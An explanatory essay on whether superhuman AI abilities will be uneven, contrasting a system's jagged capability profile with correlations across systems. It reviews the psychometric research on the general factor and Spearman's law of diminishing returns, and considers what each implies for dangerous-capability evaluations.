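# Will superhuman AI capabilities be uneven, and what would that mean for evaluations?

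## Two meanings of an uneven capability profile

Artificial intelligence systems do some things much better than people and other things worse, and no person has the same mixture. One example is GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2026. OpenAI reports on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems that runs up to research level, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. But the model is weak at making sense of a scene at a glance. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for intuitive reasoning about pictures, it passed 53.6% of the tasks even at its maximum reasoning effort, while human participants passed 93.1%. One of the tasks is to work out the hidden label on a beaker from the evenly spaced numbers on the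 beakers beside it.

We don't know whether gaps like this one will widen or close as AI systems pass human level, and the answer matters a good deal for safety testing. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon. Developers use it to find out whether the system has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards.

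OpenAI gives no score for human experts on FrontierMath, so the case that Astra outdoes them rests mostly on the long-open problems. Weak spots also change over time. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, was one until recently, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of the levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. Its score depended heavily on the set-up. Astra scored 99.9% when the software around it preserved its earlier reasoning between steps, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep.

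Other models also make mistakes on images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four prompts in a related family correctly on every repeated run. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrong in four tries, so although the exam is good evidence that simple failures still exist, it can't reliably show how common they are in ordinary use.

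### Abilities measured against people

A capability profile is a system's scores on a set of abilities, listed separately instead of averaged. Raw percentages make a poor profile because they also depend on how hard each test is. A system that scores 98% on one exam and 54% on another may have uneven abilities, or the second exam may be harder for everyone.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, get round this by putting every score on a human scale:

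rescaled score = (system's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual people typically fall from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Morris and colleagues use this measure to compare an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people. On the AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, the human average was 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. The model's two abilities are therefore about three human standard deviations apart, and the real gap is probably wider, because only the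 mathematics comparison is with experts.

Jaggedness is how much these rescaled scores vary within one system. Morris and colleagues also condense this variation into a single index. A system that beat people by the same margin on every test would have no jaggedness, however large the margin. People have strengths and weaknesses too, but the human average on each test already reflects the ones they share, so the measure captures only how a system's pattern differs from the human one.

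How uneven a profile looks also depends on the list of abilities. Morris and colleagues note that psychologists' standard scheme has ten to twenty broad categories, while a European catalogue of job skills has about 14,000 entries. A short list can hide a serious weakness behind a respectable average, but a list of 14,000 is almost unreadable.

The idea predates language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for low-level perception. This became known as Moravec's paradox, because people find perception easy and reasoning hard. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, showed a similar pattern. According to Morris and colleagues, it handled complex language tasks after a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

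The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI help improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar, and the researchers called the boundary between the two a "jagged technological frontier". VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* credits the term to Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the study. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later spoke of "jagged intelligence", and Gans (2026) took that phrase from him in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. All of these writers were describing the strengths and weaknesses of a system, or of a kind of system, as a person encounters them.

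### Correlation and the general factor

People also call abilities "uneven" when skill at one task only weakly predicts skill at another. This is a claim about a group, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the members of a group. To compute it, we express each member's score on each test as a number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, multiply each member's two results together, and average the products. If the correlation is 1, each score exactly determines the other, and if it is 0, the scores have no straight-line relation. Because correlation is measured across a group, it is undefined for one person's or one AI system's scores on two tests.

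When psychologists give a varied set of mental tests to a large sample of people, the scores all correlate positively. People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at rotating shapes in their heads. This finding is the positive manifold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported an early version of it in 1904, and he proposed that a single dimension runs through all the tests. Psychologists call it the general factor, or g: the single statistical dimension that best accounts for the positive correlations. (Spearman also thought that g mattered less among more able people, an idea that psychologists now call Spearman's law of diminishing returns.)

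The simplest mathematical form of the proposal is the one-factor model:

score on test j = (loading of test j × g) + a part specific to test j

Scores here are measured in standard deviations from the group's average. Each person has their own value of g, which is the same on every test. Each test has its own loading, which measures how strongly the test reflects the general factor. The specific part covers everything else, including skills that only that test requires and luck on the day.

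The model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another. It therefore predicts that the correlation between two tests must equal the product of their loadings, which researchers can check. If three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their correlations should be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The square of a loading gives the share of a test's variation that g accounts for, so g accounts for 64%, 49% and 36% of the variation in these tests, or about half on average.

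Researchers often use a related tool, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation. The first component is the best such sum, and people often treat it as a stand-in for g, but it overstates how much of the variation g explains. In the example with three loadings, the first component captures about 66% of the variation, although g accounts for only 50%, because the weighted sum also includes some of the specific parts. Even with three unrelated tests, the first component would capture a third of the variation. A claim such as "one component explains 40% of the differences between models" therefore means little unless we know how many tests were included.

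A large general factor does not show that there is one underlying ability. If every test drew on many small skills, and any two tests shared some of them, the scores would correlate positively and a general factor would appear. The factor summarizes how the members of a group differ, but does not identify what causes those differences.

### Three systems and one factor

An invented example shows how much the two meanings differ. The table gives the scores of three AI systems on three tests, in human standard deviations above the human average.

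| | Image puzzles | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| System B | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average of the three | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first way to read the table is down its columns, comparing the systems on the same test. B beats A by exactly one on every test, and C beats B by exactly one. Relative to each test's average, A scores −1 on every test, B scores 0 and C scores +1. Every pair of tests correlates at 1. The one-factor model fits perfectly with all loadings at 1 and no specific parts, so one factor explains every difference between the systems.

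Each row shows a system that is two human standard deviations better at mathematics than at image puzzles. System C is superhuman by most standards on all three tests, since a score of 3 beats roughly 99.9% of people, but it is as uneven as System A. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 700 would match C at image puzzles and about one in 3.5 million at mathematics.

Both readings are correct. Calculating a correlation starts by subtracting each test's average, and in this example all of the unevenness is in those averages (2, 3 and 4). The subtraction therefore removes the unevenness before anyone looks for a general factor.

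Jaggedness can even grow while the correlations stay perfect. If the profiles were instead (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9), one factor would still explain every difference, but the gap between the best and worst ability would grow from two standard deviations to four and then six. Scores can also be uncorrelated when each system's profile is nearly flat. Four systems that score (2.1, 2.0), (2.0, 2.1), (1.9, 2.0) and (2.0, 1.9) on two tests have a correlation of zero, though each system's two scores differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

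Something similar happens in Gans's economic model, which concerns reliability from one task to the next. Gans treats what an AI system knows as points scattered at random along a line of tasks, with errors growing in the gaps between them, and compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long ones. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. Much of this follows from the assumption that new knowledge is added at random. A developer who aimed training data at the widest gaps would make the system's reliability more even.

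A lot of disagreement about uneven AI comes from using evidence on one of these meanings to answer the other. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that among humans, one skill often predicts similar skills, but that "this is not the case in the jagged landscape of AI". That is a claim about correlation, which the evidence beside it does not test. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school word problems, such as that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were a bit small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. This is a fair example of jaggedness, since the size of a kiwi would presumably not confuse many adults. But if every model loses about the same number of points, their ranking stays the same, and a model's score on the original problems still predicts its score on the altered ones.

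Read charitably, the essay is right that someone who knows only how human abilities go together will make bad guesses about an AI system. Those guesses would improve a lot once the person had seen a few other AI systems.

Conversely, one factor could account for most of the differences among a hundred language models even if the models lacked rounded, human-like ability, as systems A, B and C show.

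For someone running a dangerous-capability evaluation, the two meanings lead to different errors. Suppose the mathematics column measured a dangerous skill instead, and a fourth system scored 4 on image puzzles. An evaluator who expected a human-like profile would guess 4 for the dangerous skill. An evaluator who had already tested A, B and C would guess 6, and would be right if the new system followed the same pattern. Jaggedness doesn't make the second guess less accurate, because the gap between the two scores is the same in all three earlier systems. But the second guess would be too low if the developer had trained the new system unusually hard on the dangerous skill, and the evaluator couldn't detect that from the perfect correlation among the earlier three.

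## Spearman's law of diminishing returns: do abilities separate in more able people?

The one-factor model gives each test a single loading that applies to everyone. Charles Spearman came to doubt that this held across the whole range of ability. In 1927 he reported the average correlation among 12 tests for two groups of children. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) gives these averages as 0.47 for 78 children of normal ability and 0.78 for 22 children he labelled "defective". If the 12 tests had equal loadings, g would account for about 78% of the variation in scores among the less able children and 47% among the others.

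Spearman borrowed the name of his law from economics, where diminishing returns means, for example, that a farmer who keeps adding fertiliser to the same field gets a smaller extra harvest each time. He thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and wrote that the more of it a person has, "the less advantage accrues to his ability from further increments of it". *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) quotes this line before testing the idea on AI programs. If extra g adds little to the scores of able people, then differences in g among them also have little effect on their scores. How well they do on each test depends more on their specific skills, so their scores on different tests are less correlated.

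The law (SLODR) is therefore about correlation, not jaggedness. Able people's abilities are still related, since a correlation of 0.47 is substantial. But if the trend continued past the top of the human range, a score on one test would become a steadily worse guide to scores on the others.

### A century of comparisons

The law attracted little attention until 1989, when the psychologists Detterman and Daniel rediscovered it. They compared college students to people with intellectual disabilities, and high-school students with high IQs to those with low IQs. In both comparisons, the correlations were lower in the more able group. They then took the representative samples of adults and children used to set norms for the Wechsler IQ tests, and divided each sample into five ability groups. According to Tucker-Drob, the average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 in the lowest groups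 (IQ below 78) to about 0.4 in the highest (IQ above 122).

Those figures seem to be corrected for unreliability, the random error in a test that lowers its correlations with everything else. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, quote the uncorrected averages for groups that Detterman and Daniel formed by score on a single subtest, Information.

| Average correlation between subtests | Lowest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest group |
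|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wechsler test for children | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Wechsler test for adults | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On each test, nearly two thirds of the total drop occurs between the lowest group and the second lowest, and the top two groups are practically the same. The higher groups alone, in the right-hand half of the table, would give little reason to propose a law.

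Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, pooled 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. They found that g loadings and the average correlation between tests both decrease as ability rises, and that the effect stayed nearly constant throughout the century. SLODR is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a few samples. However, most of the studies split people into groups and compared the correlations, as Spearman did, and pooling can't remove any flaw in that method.

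The size of the effect varies much more across studies than its direction. In a 2006 study by Kane, Oakland and Brand, included in Tucker-Drob's review, one common factor accounted for 52% of the variation in the less able group and 29% in the more able group. In a 2003 Spanish study, Abad and colleagues found a gap of about 12 percentage points in a general sample of adults but only about 2 points among university applicants. We would expect this difference if the least able people produce most of the effect, since few of them apply to university.

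Some studies found no evidence for the law. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns in normative samples*, by Saklofske, Yang and colleagues, found none in later editions of the same Wechsler tests, using standardisation data from several countries. Nesselroade and Thompson (1995) found the same number of factors and the same sizes of loadings in more and less able adult twins aged 49 to 92. Facon (2004) found no sign of SLODR in 574 children aged 4 to 9. Facon (2006) did find it in children aged 7 to 15, with a larger gap at the older ages, so the effect might emerge only as children develop.

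Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, help explain why studies of children disagree. They tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, in samples of about 800 to 4,000. They split each sample at the median of the test with the highest loading and ran a principal component analysis on the other three tests. The first component explained more of the variation in the less able half at every age and in both sexes, as SLODR predicts, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Either a small effect or a slight artefact of the tests would produce this pattern.

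Newer and larger studies favour a small effect in childhood. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* combines 29 samples from the standardisation of 20 German tests, covering 42,207 children and adolescents. Loadings fell as ability rose, and age had no significant overall influence on the size of the effect. Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, analysed 4,129 people from the German Wechsler samples. Petrova (2026), in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower*, reports that they found the effect at every age from two to nearly ninety. It was fairly steady in childhood and grew sharply between mid-adolescence and the late twenties. Facon therefore probably found no effect in 574 young children because the sample was too small.

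If SLODR is real, it should also show up outside IQ tests. General intelligence should predict school results best among less able pupils, while broad abilities such as working memory should predict them best among more able ones. Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky (2025) examine this prediction for mathematics in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*. As the title indicates, the links between mental abilities and mathematics achievement depend on a pupil's general ability level.

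### Why abilities might separate

One explanation is that everyone relies on a central process, perhaps basic processing speed, and that a deficit in it holds every ability down. Detterman and Daniel argued this way, and so did the psychologist Mike Anderson in the 1990s. In a simple version, a person's score on any task equals the lower of their central capacity and their skill at that task. Among people whose central capacity is below all of their skills, each person gets the same score on everything, so the tests correlate perfectly. Among people whose central capacity is above all of their skills, each score depends only on the skill for that task, so the correlations are zero if those skills are unrelated.

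Fogarty and Stankov reject the law but accept this in the extreme case, where a brain hardly functions and will do badly at everything, so abilities have to go together at the very bottom. Reaction times also provide some evidence. Der and Deary (2003) found that reasoning test scores had a curved relation to simple reaction time, in the direction SLODR predicts, but a straight-line relation to more complex reaction times.

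The other main explanation is that hard items need several specialised skills, which people acquire at different times and for different reasons, while easy items need little beyond general ability. Tucker-Drob suggests that complex behaviour combines simpler behaviours, so someone who has mastered more of the simple ones has a wider choice of complex skills to specialise in, and two such people will often choose differently. In 1996, Ian Deary and colleagues compared this to household spending. Poor families all spend their money on food, housing and clothes, while rich families spend the surplus on whatever interests them.

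These explanations imply different patterns at higher levels of ability. If the correlations fall because a bottleneck is removed, they should stop falling once central capacity no longer limits anyone, and they do seem to level off in Detterman and Daniel's top two groups. Specialisation could keep lowering them, because there are always harder tasks that need rarer combinations of skills. Two rows of averages are not enough to choose between the explanations, particularly as the tests may have been too easy for the top group.

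Neither explanation fits the findings on age well. Both imply that abilities should separate as children become more able and come back together as old people decline. Tucker-Drob found partial evidence of the opposite in both age groups, and Blum and Holling also found that correlations between abilities rise with age. Breit and colleagues describe a more complicated pattern, in which g weakens in early childhood, strengthens from about age eight into early adulthood and weakens again between the thirties and about sixty. Tucker-Drob suggests that the demands on children grow as fast as their abilities, so they never have capacity to spare, but he calls this idea purely speculative.

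### Easy tests, hard tests and skewed scores

SLODR may instead be an artifact of the tests. Most IQ tests are designed for people of roughly average ability. Very able people get nearly everything right, and the few points that separate them depend largely on luck. This ceiling effect would lower the correlations in the able group even if g mattered just as much for them. Fogarty and Stankov compare it to ranking weightlifters with a set of moderate weights.

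To address this, they used harder tasks. From 141 fifteen-year-old boys at an Australian private school, they picked 25 with aptitude scores equivalent to an IQ above 112 and 20 with scores equivalent to an IQ below 88. One of the four tasks was to find figures hidden in a larger drawing, and another was to spot which note had changed when a tune was repeated. The other two involved changes to a set of letters and to the order of three tones. The boys did each task on its own and then two at once, pairing a picture or letter task with a listening task. All the boys did the same tasks, although Hernández-Orallo describes the able group as getting harder problems than the others.

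The result was the opposite of what SLODR predicts. The correlation between the two paired tasks was 0.44 in the able group and −0.02 in the less able group. When Fogarty and Stankov added the boys' aptitude scores as a third measure, the first principal component accounted for 67% of the variation among the able boys and 37% among the others. Three unrelated measures would give only slightly less than 37%. The spread of scores and the reliability of the tests were similar in the two groups, which makes a simple floor effect less likely.

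This is weak evidence, though, because there were so few boys. Fogarty and Stankov report a z-value of 1.70 for the difference between the two correlations, just above the 1.64 that a one-sided test requires. The standard formula, applied to their correlations and group sizes, gives about 1.5, which falls short. Their test of the whole set of correlations was not significant either (p = 0.16). The experiment gives good reason to think that task difficulty can weaken or reverse the pattern, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

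Their second study used tests that are easy for everyone and depend on speed, such as checking whether two numbers are identical. The participants were mostly first-year psychology students in Sydney. The first component accounted for 60% of the variation among the 28 most able and 58% among the 29 least able, so there was no sign of SLODR. But the "low" group had IQs between 92 and 103. Fogarty and Stankov point out that neither study included people with the very low scores that account for most of the effect in Detterman and Daniel's data.

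Skewed scores, which have a longer tail on one side, can cause a similar problem. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, simulated test data without any real SLODR and then split the simulated people into groups in the traditional way. A modest skew was enough to produce apparent SLODR or its reverse, and the researchers broadly reproduced this in real data from a study of twins reared apart. They report that positive skew, with the long tail at the top, produced SLODR. This is a separate problem from the ceiling effect, because a ceiling bunches scores at the top and so gives negative skew.

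Even illness or boredom could contribute to this pattern. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated a disturbance, such as low motivation or trouble with the language, that affected some people more than others. This also made g look more important among low scorers. Presumably, people who feel ill do badly on every test that day and end up in the low-scoring group, where their low scores across all the tests raise the correlations between tests.

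### Range restriction

The most general statistical objection is that a correlation can be lower in one group just because its members differ less from one another, an effect called range restriction. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who wrote a standard work on g, argued in 1998 that more able groups usually have a lower variance (the square of the standard deviation).

For two tests with equal loadings, the calculation is short:

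correlation = variance due to g ÷ (variance due to g + specific variance)

Suppose both tests have loadings of 0.8, and g has a variance of 1 in the whole population. Then g contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the variance of each test, the specific part contributes the other 0.36, and the correlation is 0.64. In a group where the variance of g is half as large, an extra unit of g still adds 0.8 to each score, and the specific parts vary as much as before. But g contributes only 0.32, so the correlation falls to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.36), or 0.47.

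An extra unit of g still adds the same amount to each score, so the loadings have not changed in the sense that matters. A researcher could easily miss this if she expressed the scores in the smaller group's own standard deviations, as factor analysis programs often do. She would then report loadings of 0.69 and might conclude that g had become less important.

Range restriction lowers correlations in any group that varies less than the population, including a group of less able people. If g follows a bell curve and we split the population at the average, g has the same variance in both halves, about 0.36, and the correlation in the example drops from 0.64 to 0.39 in both. Range restriction can therefore create the appearance of SLODR only if the able group varies less than the other group, for example because a ceiling hides the differences among its members.

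If the tests had the same loadings and the same specific variance in both groups, the same formula gives Spearman's 0.78 and 0.47 only if the variance of g was about four times as large among the 22 less able children as among the 78 others. That is possible in a small group that may have been very mixed. A large difference in variance is less plausible for Detterman and Daniel's extreme groups. Their cut-offs of 78 and 122 lie equally far from the average IQ of 100, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the two groups would have had about the same spread. A strong ceiling or an unusually long tail at the bottom could still account for the difference.

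Matching the spread of scores in the groups can make a big difference. In 1996 Deary and colleagues used a method that gave their groups of schoolchildren similar distributions of scores. Tucker-Drob reports that the first component then explained only about 2 percentage points more of the variation in the less able group. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports a larger gap for what appears to be the same sample of about 10,500 Irish children, split into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. The first component explained 43.6% of the variation among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. The two accounts may describe different analyses. If the matching explains the difference between them, most of the raw gap came from unequal spread.

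### Fitting a curve instead of splitting the sample

Tucker-Drob's study avoids several of these problems. He used data from the 6,273 people, aged 4 to 101, in the standardisation sample of the Woodcock-Johnson III, an American battery of mental tests. The tests covered seven broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and processing speed.

He didn't divide people into able and less able groups. He added a curve to the one-factor model:

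score on ability j = constant + (a × g) + (b × g²) + a part specific to ability j

Each ability has its own a and b, and further terms allow for age. If b is zero, the relation is a straight line and each extra unit of g adds the same amount to the score. If b is negative, the curve flattens towards the top and each extra unit adds less than the one before, as in Spearman's fertiliser analogy.

A test with too many easy items would bend the line in the same way, as Tucker-Drob shows with simulated data. To avoid this, he used scores from a Rasch model, in which the chance of getting an item right depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. Anywhere on the scale, a 10-point increase in ability raises the chance of success from 50% to 75% on an item that matched the person's original ability, so adding easy items doesn't distort the scores. He also checked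 that the scores didn't pile up at either end.

The estimate of b was negative for all seven abilities among schoolchildren, college students and other adults. It was statistically significant for four abilities in the schoolchildren, two in the students and five in the adults. Fluid reasoning in adults is a typical case. Reasoning scores rise at a rate of about 23 points per standard deviation of g for people one standard deviation below the average in g, and about 11 points for people one standard deviation above it. Given the amount of variation specific to reasoning, g therefore accounts for about 83% of the variation in reasoning scores at the lower level and 54% at the higher one.

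The artefacts described above don't easily explain this result. There are no groups with unequal spreads to compare, and the pattern was very similar when Tucker-Drob kept only people within one standard deviation of the average, where the tests have plenty of items. When Murray and colleagues applied newer methods of this kind to their skewed data, they found no false evidence of curved loadings. However, Sorjonen and Melin found that disturbances during testing can produce data that meet some of the newer criteria for SLODR too. A Rasch model also assumes that easy and hard items measure the same ability. If the hard items on a reasoning test really measure something else, the line can bend for that reason, although this would be close to the specialisation explanation.

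Correlations between abilities can fall because the variance due to g shrinks or because the variance specific to each ability grows. Only growth in the specific variance would scatter a person's scores more widely around the level that their g predicts. In Tucker-Drob's model, each ability has the same specific variance at every level of g, so the correlations fall only because the variance due to g shrinks. On that reading, able people's scores are as scattered as anyone else's. Detterman and Daniel made the stronger claim that people without deficits vary more from one ability to the next. Lower correlations are consistent with that claim but don't establish it.

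### How large the effect is and how far up it goes

Across all seven abilities together, Tucker-Drob found that g's share of the variation was about 20 to 45 percentage points lower at the 93rd percentile of g than at the 7th. His published coefficients imply a difference near 20 points for the schoolchildren and near 45 for the adults.

The large German study of children and adolescents had a similar result. The average coefficient on the squared term was −0.046 (95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028). If the scores and g are both in standard deviations and a typical test has a loading of 0.7, g's share falls from about 58% at the 7th percentile to 39% at the 93rd. This 19-point drop is very close to Tucker-Drob's result for schoolchildren. The 0.7 is an assumption, but other plausible loadings don't change the result much.

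Abilities are probably less closely correlated in more able people. The drop of about 20 points across most of the population is moderate, and the general factor still explains a good deal at the 93rd percentile. The 45-point figure for adults is less trustworthy because it depends partly on a few curves that become almost flat near the top. Of the explanations, a central bottleneck best fits the concentration of the effect at the low end, but no study has tested it directly against specialisation.

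The evidence is sparse for the most able people, where it would be most useful for thinking about superhuman systems. Detterman and Daniel's top group started at an IQ of 122, about the 93rd percentile, and had no upper limit, but most people above 122 are only a little above it. A representative sample of 6,273 people would include only eight or nine who were more than three standard deviations above the average, and tests like the Woodcock-Johnson have few items hard enough to tell those people apart.

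Extending the fitted curves doesn't help, because Tucker-Drob warns that curves of this type are poor guides beyond the range of the data. In his own results, for example, the curve for verbal knowledge in adults of average age peaks at about the 96th percentile of g and then turns downward, which would mean that the most able people know less than those just below them.

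## The ability profiles of exceptionally able people

Weaker correlations among able people make it harder to predict one of their scores from another, but they don't show any one person's profile. To see individual profiles, researchers need several scores from each of many very able people, on tests hard enough to distinguish them. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth comes closest to providing this. According to Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50-year study teach us about giftedness* (2022), it has tracked more than 5,000 students since 1971 and is now directed by the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow.

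The study avoids the ceiling effect by giving children a test meant for older students. The SAT is an American college admissions exam, normally taken at 17 or 18, with a mathematical and a verbal section. These children took it before they were about 13. Several hundred of them scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 on the verbal section, which only one child in 10,000 manages at that age. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) point out in *Intellectual Precocity* that if they had waited until 17 or 18, essentially all of these children would have scored near the maximum. They would then have looked equally good at everything.

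### Tilt and what it predicts

Lubinski, Benbow and their colleagues call the gap between a person's mathematical and verbal scores "tilt". *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives the example of one person who scores 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal, and another who scores 500 and 300. Both have a mathematical tilt of 200 points, though the first is far more able. Tilt is roughly jaggedness measured across only two abilities.

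Overall ability still matters a good deal at the top. Lubinski and Benbow describe more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, whom researchers divided into quarters by total SAT score. Over 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent or an income in the top 5%.

Tilt is a better guide to which field a person will do well in. In the late 1970s, 563 of the participants also took tests of spatial ability, and researchers followed them up at ages 18, 23, 33 and 48. By 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Those who had published in the humanities or social sciences had mostly been stronger verbally than spatially at 13, while those with patents had mostly been stronger spatially. People who published in science, technology, engineering or mathematics tended to be high on all three abilities,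 so an exceptional career doesn't require a lopsided profile.

The two SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation between four types of achievement (patents and three fields of publication), and spatial ability added another 7.5%. That is impressive for tests taken 35 years earlier, but 82% of the variation remained unexplained.

The pattern also holds among the one-in-10,000 scorers. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel et al., 2016) followed 259 of them from a separate talent search at Duke University until they were about 40. By then, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents. Nearly all had been far better at both mathematical and verbal reasoning than a typical person with a PhD, yet they mostly went into fields that used the stronger of the two. An uneven profile can therefore shape a whole career even when it contains nothing that most people would call a weakness.

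Some of the apparent effect of tilt could come from interest, because someone who likes mathematics at 13 will probably practise it more. *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (2019) tested a combination of abilities and preferences in 677 gifted 13-year-olds, and the combination distinguished different kinds of eminence 35 years later.

Coyle (2018), in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, reports similar results outside the gifted population. In a representative sample of young Americans, mathematical tilt predicted degrees and jobs in science and engineering, and verbal tilt predicted degrees and jobs in the humanities. The average effect was about 0.35 in standardised units. Coyle attributes this to investment, in that time spent on mathematics improves mathematical ability but leaves less time for reading. He also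 found that, once he had removed g, people with a mathematical tilt tended to be weaker on other verbal tests. This is poor evidence of a trade-off, because a low verbal score itself contributes to a mathematical tilt.

Coyle says that tilt is unrelated to g, but this result is mostly arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that able people are no more uneven than anyone else. The gifted study measured level by adding the two scores and tilt by subtracting one from the other. If two sets of scores have the same spread, their sum and their difference always have a correlation of zero. The correlation would still be zero if tilts grew much larger among able people, provided they grew in both directions. A proper test would measure whether the size of the tilt, regardless of its direction, increases with ability.

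### Why high peaks look uneven

We should expect to see some mathematical prodigies with unremarkable verbal scores even if Spearman's law were false and the correlation between abilities were the same at every level, so the existence of such people doesn't show that abilities are less correlated among the most able.

Suppose that mathematical and verbal ability correlate at 0.7 throughout the population, that the relation is a straight line, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the average. Then:

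expected verbal score = 0.7 × mathematical score

People who score +2 in mathematics will average +1.4 on the verbal test, a gap of 0.6. People who score +4 in mathematics will average +2.8, a gap of 1.2. The gap doubles even though the relation between the two abilities is the same.

The one-factor model explains the gap. If both tests have the same loading on g, then g accounts for 70% of the variation in each test and, on average, 70% of a person's score. A mathematical score of +4 is therefore typically 2.8 from g and 1.2 from the part specific to mathematics, and only the 2.8 carries over to the verbal test. Someone selected for an extreme score has probably done well on both parts, and the more extreme the score, the larger the part that won't carry over.

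Individuals vary around these averages. If scores follow a bell curve, about 20% of people who score +2 in mathematics do at least as well on the verbal test, compared with about 5% of those who score +4. A flat profile is therefore rare among record-holders, even though verbal scores vary just as much around their average at +4 as at +2.

The gifted samples look much like this. A score that one child in 10,000 reaches is about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. If two tests correlate at 0.7, a child with that score on one has an expected score on the other of 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which about one child in 200 reaches. Roughly a third of the children right at the one-in-10,000 cut-off would miss the top 1% on the other test. Lubinski and Benbow report that among children in the top one in 10,000 for mathematics, some had even more impressive verbal scores, while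 others were only around the cut-off for the top 1%. They rightly call these profiles highly diverse, but the straight line predicts about this much diversity, so it gives no independent support to Spearman's law.

### Selecting on general ability

The result changes if we pick people for high g instead of a high score on one test. Suppose mathematics and verbal ability both have g loadings of 0.8. People with g = 2 average 1.6 on each test, and people with g = 4 average 3.2, so the expected gap between the two scores is zero in both groups. Each person's specific strengths and weaknesses still produce a typical gap of about 0.7 in one direction or the other, but that figure is the same at every level of g.

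If the tests have unequal loadings, the gap between average scores again grows with g. When one test has a loading of 0.9 and the other 0.5, people with g = 2 average 1.8 and 1.0, a gap of 0.8. At g = 8 the averages would be 7.2 and 4.0, a gap of 3.2. (Nobody has a g of 8. On a bell curve, the most able of eight billion people would be at about 6.3.) As before, the correlation between the tests doesn't change. The gap grows because each extra unit of g adds 0.9 to one score and only 0.5 to the other.

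These two kinds of unevenness look different across a group. People selected for a high score on any one test score lower on the others, while people selected for high g all tend to score lower on the same tests, those with low g loadings.

Children with high IQs do seem to lag on the same tests. The Wechsler test for children has four main parts: verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and processing speed. *The Cognitive Profile of Gifted Children Compared to Those of Their Parents* selected children with a total IQ of at least 120. Their verbal and reasoning scores were distributed much like their total IQs, but most were only average or above average in working memory and processing speed.

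*From High Intellectual Potential to Asperger Syndrome*, a systematic review, describes Liratni and Pry's more extreme sample of 60 children, whose total IQ averaged 135.1. They averaged 140.6 on verbal comprehension and 113.4 on processing speed, or 2.7 and 0.9 standard deviations above the norm. Some of this difference probably arises because speed tests usually reflect g less than vocabulary tests do. The way the test computes total IQ also contributes, because verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning supply six of its ten core subtests. Choosing children by total IQ therefore partly means choosing them for those two abilities.

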